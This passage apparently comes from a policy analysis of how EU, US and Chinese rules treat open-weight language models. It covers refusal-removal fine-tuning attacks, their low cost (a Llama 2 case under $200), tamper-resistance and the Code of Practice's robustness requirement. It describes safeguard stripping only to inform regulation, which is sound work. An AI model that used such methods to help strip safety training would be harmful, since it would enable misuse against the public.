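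This objection holds for a different kind of rule. A lawmaker could set a standard for how a model behaves by default with ordinary users, much as product-safety law covers normal use. Releasing the weights would weaken that standard a little, since even harmless fine-tuning can wear down refusals, but it wouldn't make the standard meaningless. Lawmakers couldn't claim, however, that such a standard limits what a determined person can get from the model, which is the purpose of a robustness target.

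Regulators could also keep the target workable by shrinking A again, to count only attacks below a certain cost. A rule might require that nobody can push the success rate above 1% by spending less than $10,000 on tampering. The logic is sound, because the rule defines a class of attackers that publication doesn't enlarge. It would also force regulators to state which attackers they are worried about. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators usually leave this implicit, and suggests that they write down the assumed attacker's skill, knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time before testing starts.

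Once the weights are public, only one person has to pay to remove the safeguards, because others can use the altered copy. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 altering the largest Llama 2, which comes to less than 40 cents each if 500 misusers share the result. If a new defense made removal a thousand times more expensive, the price would be up to $200,000, or $400 each, and a single wealthy group could pay it and give the copy away. The cap therefore has to reflect the richest person willing to publish an altered model, not the typical misuser. Current defenses fall far short of that. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a model that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning may hold out for only minutes, at a cost to the attacker of tens of dollars. Whether better defenses could support such a standard depends on their tamper resistance, which refusal rates don't measure.

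### Limits on what the unprotected model can do

A rule could also limit the model's abilities. For example, it could require that a model with every safeguard removed not complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network in any of ten attempts. Kimi K3 would have failed, because it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. If a model passed, removing its refusals after release would not undermine the result, because it had been tested without them. Publishing the weights would not add attackers whom the testers had deliberately excluded, and the provider would not need to patch refusals or trace whoever removed them.

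Such a limit also has a weakness, because people can add abilities to a model as well as remove its refusals. Someone might train the model on dangerous material or connect it to better tools, so testers have to try this themselves before release. OpenAI did this for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Testers may still miss something that a later attacker finds. Better testing can reduce this error in measuring the model's abilities, but it can't make a refusal rate hold when anyone can remove the model's refusals.

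A limit on abilities is also harsher on open-weight models than on closed ones with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues accept this, arguing that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one because a hosted model's provider can reduce some of the risk with filters and account checks. They also cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous ability increases when its safeguards are removed. If that continues, a low refusal-test score will be less informative about each new generation of open models.

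## Which open-weight models does the EU AI Act exempt, and which does it bring back in?

The EU's AI Act exempts the publisher of an open-weight model from three duties, all concerning paperwork and representation, if the licence is free and open-source and the model is not one of the most advanced. The Act calls the most advanced models general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their publishers get no exemption and must also assess and reduce the risk of misuse, as developers of closed models in the same class must. Someone who removes the refusals from a published model almost never takes on any of these duties.

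The Act, in force since August 2024, has different open-source exemptions for AI models and AI systems. A set of weights is a model, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window. Moonshot supplied a model when it published the weights of Kimi K3, and a school-software firm that builds a tutoring app on K3 supplies a system.

### Systems: Article 2(12)

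Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but the exceptions are broad. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". It does not cover practices that the Act bans, high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants, or systems with transparency duties under Article 50. Article 50 applies to chatbots and programs that generate images, audio, video or text, which is most of what people build on a language model. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The exemption therefore covers an open-source spam filter but not an open-source tutoring app, although the app's provider may have to do little more than tell pupils that they are talking to an AI.

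Article 25(4) requires companies that supply parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its maker on the information and technical help they will provide. It has a smaller exemption for publishers of free and open-source tools, but explicitly excludes general-purpose models from it. It is hard to see how Moonshot could sign agreements with everyone who downloads K3, but the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

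### Models: Articles 53(2) and 54(6)

Most of the detail on models comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

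The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can produce language, or images or video from text. It estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (word fragments). By this estimate, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so even fairly small chat models count.

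The provider is whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the download is free, the company is in Beijing, or another company's platform hosts the file. The table shows what a provider has to do.

| Duty | Ordinary licence | Free and open-source | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
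| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers outside it, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, Article 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

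The reasons for these rules are in the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles. According to recital 102, free and open-source models contribute to research, innovation and growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use is already very transparent, so formal documentation would add little. Under recital 103, the exemption doesn't cover anyone who charges for a model or otherwise makes money from access to it. Two duties remain, according to recital 104, because published weights don't reveal what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

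This reasoning holds up better for companies that want to build on a model than for anyone concerned with misuse. An exempt publisher doesn't have to keep technical documentation, which covers how it tested the model and what the evaluations found, and nobody can learn those results from the weights. But the exemption doesn't remove any safeguard duty, because Article 53 imposes none on models below the systemic-risk class. A closed model of the same size doesn't have to resist misuse either. The 21 small models that Hossain and colleagues tampered with were below that class. A model with 8 billion weights would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold for systemic risk.

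### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, requires an additional licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users, or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses. A licence may require users to credit the publisher and to share modified versions on the same terms.

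Two of the best-known open-weight models appear not to qualify for the exemption. Moonshot asks companies that use Kimi K3 on a large scale to get a commercial licence, according to *Η κινεζική Moonshot αλλάζει τους κανόνες της AI* (Νιάκα, 2026). Meta requires high-revenue users of Muse Spark Open to sign a separate agreement, which looks very much like the commercial licences on the Commission's list. Meta also requires products to display "Built with Muse", but this is closer to an attribution requirement and might be acceptable by itself.

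Charging for a model also ends the exemption. The Commission's definition of charging includes making people buy support before they can get the model, offering it only on a website that carries paid advertisements, and asking for personal data in return, unless the publisher uses the data strictly for security. A publisher may sell optional services alongside a model that everyone can use for free. To keep the exemption, it must also publish enough information about the model's inputs, outputs, abilities and limits for others to build with it.

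A publisher can take some precautions against misuse and still qualify for the exemption. Under paragraph 79 of the guidelines, it may verify its users' identities, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. Under paragraph 84, the licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. This should allow a clause against developing nerve agents but not one against competing with the publisher. The Commission is more lenient about use restrictions than the Open Source Initiative. But neither precaution will stop someone determined to misuse the model. Since the licence must allow redistribution, the publisher can check only the people who download the model directly from it, and any of them may post it elsewhere.

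### When the exemption ends

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well ahead, so the two weeks can start before training does.

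Kimi K3 very probably exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The newer version, K3.1 Pro, uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so each training token takes about 6 × 104 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP, and 16 trillion tokens are enough to reach 10^25. This estimate is rough because the Commission intends its formula for models that use all their weights at once. But the Commission's worked examples include much smaller models trained on 18 and 36 trillion tokens, and 36 trillion would put K3.1 Pro at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The two versions are probably one model in law. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the original model's life.

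A provider whose model is over the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's claim that K3 comes close to Anthropic's Fable model, which wouldn't help the company make this argument. But coming close to Fable is not the same as matching it, and the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. An open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by four to seven months might therefore fall short of the standard and still have the cyber skills that made developers restrict those closed models earlier in the year.

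In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the Commission also rejects the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because its provider has taken or plans precautions. Such a model stays in the systemic-risk class, and its provider must still reduce risk, though the precautions count towards that duty. This is the right rule for open-weight models. Otherwise a publisher could train a model to refuse harmful requests, publish the weights, and have no further duties when someone removed the refusals a day later.

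Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a harder case. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This is a precaution, but it also makes the model less capable, and the Commission invites providers to describe how they selected their data when they argue that a model lacks advanced capabilities. Moonshot could make that argument, but it is unlikely to succeed, because a model that leads the open-weight field in general ability is still advanced if it lacks one skill.

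The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and it may need to, because compute is an imperfect guide to ability. A developer that trains a small model on a large one's answers need not count the compute used to train the large model, though it must count the compute it used to generate the answers if they aren't public. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the threshold should change over time.

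Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of weights, the training data, test results and the number of users. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. The list doesn't include whether anyone can download the weights, although recital 110 includes the ease of removing safeguards among the factors that affect systemic risk. The criteria on reach suit closed models better because they are based on registered users, and nobody has to register to run a downloaded copy. The Act presumes high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

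Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate it, including by attacking it as a misuser would, and to reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article sets no maximum attack success rate or other limit, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. These duties last for the model's whole life, but some have much less effect once a model's weights are released. Protecting weights from theft achieves little when anyone can download them, and the publisher learns of incidents only if somebody reports them.

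### People who alter a published model

When someone other than the provider alters a model, the European Commission considers that person the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the alteration takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so that a third of its training compute is 10^25. Someone who wants to remove its refusals might fine-tune 100 billion weights on a million tokens of examples, which takes about 6 × 100 billion × 1 million = 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The threshold is some 17 million times higher. To reach it, they would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens, as much text as a developer might use to build a model from scratch. If they can't find out or estimate the original's training compute,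 the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, which is still more than five million times the compute they would use. Methods that edit the weights directly without further training use even less.

The result conflicts with the principle behind the threshold. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all of Llama 2's refusals with very little compute, and such a change arguably makes a significant difference to a model's risk. The threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could depart from it. But the Commission says in its answers to common questions that people who modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

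There are still good reasons for the rule. Without it, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters would have to comply with rules written for AI companies, and so would thousands of small firms. The Commission also explains the threshold by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will affect the risk. If so, the provider can reasonably be expected to foresee the effects of small ones. Removing refusals is among the most predictable changes to published weights, so it seems to belong in the original provider's assessment before release, though the guidelines don't say this outright.

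A company that sells an altered model may still have duties for its system. If the Palo Alto start-up with the uncensored GLM-5.3 offered it to Europeans as a chatbot, it would have to tell them they were dealing with an AI. It would not have to show that the chatbot was hard to misuse, with one recent exception.

### The 2026 amendments

That exception comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted in June and took effect on 27 July. The Omnibus did not change the open-source exemptions, the systemic-risk class or the Commission's powers over models. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people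 without their consent. The ban applies to open-source systems too, because Article 2(12) doesn't exempt banned practices.

The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also bars a provider from marketing any other system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it. The provider can choose the method. Recital 12 of the Omnibus mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Of the Act's provisions that affect open-weight models, this one is closest to an outcome-based safeguard requirement, though it sets no numerical threshold for "reliably".

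Compliance depends largely on how the phrase about technical modification is read, because it limits which attackers count. The Financial Times needed only minutes to strip the refusals from a text model. If a change that quick isn't significant, few open image generators could comply, since their users can run them without filters and retrain them cheaply. If it is significant, a provider can comply with refusals that users can remove in minutes. Recital 12 adds that what a provider must do about reported misuse depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. That suggests some leniency, but no court has had time to rule on it. Anyone who markets a system for making such images breaks the rule even if they stay under the one-third compute threshold, and so does anyone who uses a system to make them in a professional capacity. People who make them privately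 fall outside the Act's ban on use, though they may be breaking criminal law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.3, have until August 2027 to comply.

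Kimi K3 gets no such delay. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), less than a week before the Commission could start issuing fines. By early December there was no public sign that Moonshot had notified the Commission of the model or that the AI Office had taken any action over it. The EU has been testing Chinese open-weight models, but as part of its work on cyber defence (Chang, 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*).

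The Commission has publicly focused on closed models. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesperson said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Limited staff may be part of the reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and critics have since complained about the pace and resources of enforcement.

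A withdrawal or recall order would do little about copies people already have. Article 3 defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as aiming to get the system back or disable it. The terms presumably mean much the same for models. The Commission would address either order to the provider. Moonshot could take K3 off its own pages and stop serving it to Europeans, but it couldn't disable a file on someone else's computer. An order would still have some effect, since European companies that care about compliance would probably stop using the model.

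Recital 112 of the AI Act says that early notification is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after the release.

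## What does the EU Code of Practice ask of a provider before it publishes weights?

A provider that follows the EU's Code of Practice must decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, taking into account that people may remove its safeguards. If they aren't, it may not publish the weights. The Code doesn't define "acceptable" with a figure, so each provider sets its own limit and justifies it to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and neither Meta nor the leading Chinese publishers of open weights were on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026.

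Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of any general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, expands the brief duties in Article 55 of the AI Act into ten commitments, each with numbered measures. A provider can use its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but that evidence is not conclusive.

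### From framework to release

A company that wants to publish a model with strong hacking skills starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages risk. In it, the company divides each major risk into tiers, lists the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

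The company then identifies the model's risks. It must always assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and people losing control of the model. Signatories must assess loss of control even though the framework that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI leaves it out, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

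The plan to publish already matters at this step, because Appendix 1 of the Code lists the release strategy as a possible source of risk. It also lists how easily attackers can remove guardrails, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. The provider must write scenarios based on what it finds. For a downloadable model, an obvious scenario is that a criminal group fine-tunes away the refusals and uses it to attack hospitals.

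Testers must be able to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the misusers in the scenario could, so if the misusers could fine-tune the model, the testers must do so too. They must also measure how well the safeguards withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. Testers get the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The provider must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the new model closely resembles one already judged safe.

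The provider then decides whether to publish. Measure 4.1 ties this decision to measurable tiers of capability, which must include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, for later gains in ability, and for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

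Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safeguards, several of which are of little use to a provider that publishes weights. Filters run on the provider's servers, so they don't protect copies that others run, and trained refusals are easy to remove. Cleaning the training data has a longer-lasting effect, but the Code's example concerns data that teaches a model undesirable tendencies, not dangerous skills. The provider can also offer the model only through its own service at first and publish the weights later. Moonshot served Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights in July 2026, and AISI and CAISI published their test results during that time. Such a delay helps only if the provider is willing to change its plans based on what it learns.

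Finally, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office, of which the public gets at most a summary. In the report, the company must justify its decision to publish the weights, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, supply the relevant test results and describe the limits of each safeguard. Measure 7.3 also requires it to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

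The Code gives the AI Office no power to approve the release, and the timetable leaves it little room to object. The provider has to submit its report only by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, and the interim report need contain only the provider's justification and any wider changes in the risk landscape. This delay matters more for published weights than for a hosted model, which the provider can still fix. The AI Office might not see the detailed test results until three weeks after the weights are first downloaded.

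### Two readings of Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The provider must also take the model's release and distribution strategy into account. This could make the standard either stricter or looser for open weights.

On a strict reading of the Code, a model's safeguards must survive fine-tuning, because anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are published. Ordinary refusal training doesn't survive fine-tuning, so a provider may not publish a model whose safety rests on it. On a lenient reading, a safeguard is appropriate if it is reasonable for that kind of release. The AI Office should then expect less of a company that publishes weights, which can't filter requests or close accounts, and should accept ordinary refusal training.

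The rest of the chapter fits the strict reading much better. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a safeguard isn't appropriate just because nothing better was available. The stated purpose of Commitment 5, which contains the measure, is to keep the risks acceptable. Appendix 1 treats both the release strategy and removable guardrails as sources of risk, so taking the release into account should normally lead to stricter requirements.

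Measure 4.2 is even harder to reconcile with the lenient reading. It requires the provider to act before proceeding if the risks are unacceptable or if the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. Google, which has signed the Code, told the Financial Times that the removal of safeguards is a known challenge for all open models, so a provider could hardly argue that it did not foresee this.

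When a provider assesses risk, the glossary's definition of "model" also covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced one with few or no safeguards. After publication, anybody can make such a version, and the glossary counts use by "other actors" as use of the model. Samwald and colleagues may have been thinking mainly of unprotected versions that a company keeps for its own research, though.

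Suppose the company has decided not to publish a model that completes AISI's 32-step network attack in more than 20% of attempts. Suppose also that its model completes none of ten attempts with its refusals on, but four of ten after testers remove the refusals and train it on hacking. On the lenient reading, the company could rely on the first result and publish. The Code requires it to consider the second result as well, and that result should decide the matter because a criminal group could get the same result from a downloaded copy. The company might still offer the model through its own servers if filters and account bans kept the risk acceptable there.

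Even one success in ten attempts would be weak evidence for publishing. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the company could not claim a safety margin under its 20% limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, it would need at least 14 attempts with no successes (0.8^14 ≈ 4.4%). This calculation doesn't account for attackers who are more skilled than the company's testers.

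The Code lets a provider publish a model with weak refusals if the fully elicited model stays safely below the company's risk limit, so a strict reading that rules out all such releases goes too far. In that case the decision doesn't depend on the refusals, and they don't need to be hard to remove. Appendix 3 similarly requires testers to examine safeguards only as thoroughly as the decision to accept the risk depends on them. The Code bars release when the risk is acceptable only because of refusals that can be removed.

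The Code allows a provider to publish a model with acceptable risk, but none of the passages that might favour leniency lowers the standard for what is acceptable. The Code requires proportionality, and it was clearly written with the expectation that some providers would publish weights. It suggests withholding the weights "initially", and it accepts a public download as one way of giving outside evaluators access. Measure 4.2 even mentions adjusting the licence as a way to restrict a model, though this would not stop a criminal.

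No court has interpreted Measure 5.1. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a different commitment, on who manages risk within a company, but its methods of interpretation also apply here. They are the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, proportionality, and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The wording of Measure 5.1 alone does not settle the question. The surrounding text and the purpose point to the strict reading, with proportionality excusing models whose unprotected abilities are modest. The lenient reading also fits poorly with the principle of practical effect, because the mention of fine-tuning attacks would mean almost nothing for the models most exposed to them.

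### What changes at release

Some of a signatory's duties end when it publishes the weights, and others continue but accomplish less.

| Duty | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft (Commitment 6) | Ends |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model whose risk is unacceptable (Measure 4.2) | The provider can close its own download page, but copies remain |
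| Maintaining safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Works for the provider's own service and for later versions |
| Monitoring the model in use (Measure 3.5) | Relies mostly on public signs and volunteers |
| Reporting serious incidents (Commitment 9) | Depends on someone tracing the harm to the model |
| Updating the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Continues, but cannot change the copies |

Most of the eleven monitoring methods that Measure 3.5 gives as examples don't need the provider's servers, so a publisher can still run a bug bounty, support outside research, and search code repositories, malware collections and forums for signs of misuse. Publishing the weights also makes outside research easier. But the publisher has no logs of what people ask the copies they run themselves. If it also runs a chat service, as Moonshot does, it must monitor the model there, though a careful criminal would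 avoid that service.

The definition of monitoring has another weakness when applied to published weights. The duty lasts only until the provider stops making the model available on the market. On a literal reading, a provider that withdrew a dangerous model could stop looking for signs of misuse while thousands of people kept using their copies.

The Code sets short deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. If someone uses a private copy in an attack, the provider may never learn this. Even if it does, it won't have the attacker's prompts, which the Code calls for in the analysis of causes as far as the provider knows them.

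### Comparing a model with others

Two rules in the Code depend on comparing a model with one that already exists.

The first exempts a model from all the security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Each strong open release can therefore lift the security duties from other companies' weaker models, including closed ones.

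The Code doesn't specify how to compare models that are good at different things. Moonshot says it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the model. A closed model could therefore have less general ability than K3.1 Pro but be better at hacking, and a thief would gain something by stealing it. Exempting that closed model would defeat the purpose of the rule, so "less capable" should refer to dangerous skills as well as general ability.

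A similar problem arises when a company removes a skill from a model before publishing it but keeps the earlier version. The Code treats each version separately when it compares models for this exemption. It would make sense to do the same when publication ends security duties, so that the company keeps guarding the unpublished version. Otherwise a thief could steal that version and get the removed skill.

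The other rule, in Appendix 2, lets a provider skip the outside evaluators, the public summary and the six-monthly update of the Model Report if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not differ in any way that would materially increase the risk. The provider can claim this exemption for one risk, such as cyberattacks, and not for another.

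A provider can't use the rule to publish the weights of its own hosted model without a new assessment. The benchmark scores would be identical, but publication would let anyone remove the safeguards, which is a difference in risk under Appendix 2.

A provider also cannot easily use a rival's open model as its reference, because it would need all the information required for a full risk assessment of that model, and the weights are only part of this. The Code is therefore stricter than a plain marginal-risk argument, in which a company claims that its model adds no risk because people can already download a similar one.

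The rule is more lenient towards older models. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. This grace period is reasonable for a hosted model, but a provider that has published weights might finish the missing evaluation half a year after it could have changed the decision to publish.

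### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories as of 9 September 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi are not on the list. The signatories therefore include companies that publish some weights, such as Mistral and OpenAI, but none whose open models lead the field.

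A company may have signed even if it isn't on the list, because the Commission adds names as it confirms them and, according to its *General FAQ*, lists only signatories that agree to be listed. Meta, however, initially refused to sign. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, quotes a July 2025 post in which Joel Kaplan, who handles the company's international affairs, wrote that "Meta won't be signing it" and that Europe is on the wrong path on AI. Zhipu's absence is more surprising, because it accepted in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI that open weights need a wider safety margin than hosted models, which is close to what the Code requires.

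A company that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with the AI Act, including Article 55 if its model has systemic risk. The Commission expects the company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for example through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. The company can also expect more requests for information, including about later modifications, and for access to test its models. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, adds that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternative measures.

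Moonshot would therefore have trouble avoiding Measure 5.1 by not signing. If K3.1 Pro has systemic risk, which is very likely, the company would have to explain why removing hacking data from training keeps the risk acceptable when anyone can try to train the skills back in. It could propose a different method from the Code's, and a good one might succeed. But it would lose the main advantage of signing, which is that the Commission concentrates on checking whether a signatory keeps to the Code. Signatories can also withdraw at any time.

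Enforcement is at an early stage. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

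### Process rules with an outcome test inside

Most of the Code regulates process. A signatory has to write a Framework, test, document, assign responsibilities and report, and an inspector could check nearly all of this from the company's files. Measures 4.2 and 5.1 instead require results, namely acceptable risk and sufficiently robust safeguards, and leave the method open. Samwald and colleagues say that a provider with a more efficient method deserves recognition if it can show equal or better safety.

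This outcome test suits open weights better than a cap on the attack success rate, because the company has to account for changes attackers could make to the model. The drawback is that each company sets its own pass mark. One company could refuse to publish a model that completes AISI's network attack in 20% of attempts, while another could set its limit at 80% and might publish the same model.

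Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects to this kind of discretion. She argues that providers still partly define for themselves what safe means and when they have tested enough, and that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as choices. This is somewhat too strong for signatories, who must justify their tiers, describe how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. But her main complaint stands, because the Office still has to judge each company against criteria that the company wrote. GovAI found the same problem in biology, where providers' methods, baselines and formats differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so these models lack even a common starting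 point.

The AI Office could reject the 80% limit, because Measure 4.1 requires a company to show that its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The objection would help only if it came before the company released the weights. If a company approves a new Framework two weeks before release and takes the full five business days to submit it, the Office has about a week to object.

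## Do rules in the United States and China reach open-weight models?

American and Chinese rules apply to people who publish weights but require little of them. California's law, the first of its kind in force in the United States, makes the largest developers publish a safety plan and report on each new model, whether or not they release the weights. Neither country limits the share of harmful requests that a published model may answer, nor does either hold the publisher responsible for copies that others alter, though California came close to doing so in 2024.

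### SB 1047 and responsibility for altered copies

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The developer had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its "derivatives" from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. Derivatives included copies fine-tuned by other people, who became responsible for the result themselves only if their fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

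Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 removing the refusals from Llama 2, far below the $10 million fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047. If someone had done the same to a model covered by that bill, the original publisher would still have owed reasonable care over the altered copy. EU law also spares the person who makes such a copy, but it is less explicit about the publisher's duties.

Open-source developers objected that a publisher cannot supervise the strangers who use its model and would stop publishing if it were held responsible for what those strangers did. They also opposed requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might switch off. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which excluded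 downloaded copies.

The complaint about derivatives was harder to answer. Reasonable care is a weaker requirement than a guarantee, and the $100 million threshold exempted universities and small firms. But in 2024 nobody could make a model's refusals withstand $200 of fine-tuning, so a careful developer could not publish a model that was dangerous without them. The objectors were right that the bill would have blocked some open models, though its supporters could fairly reply that it was meant to block those models.

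Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for a different reason. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

### Federal policy in 2024 and 2025

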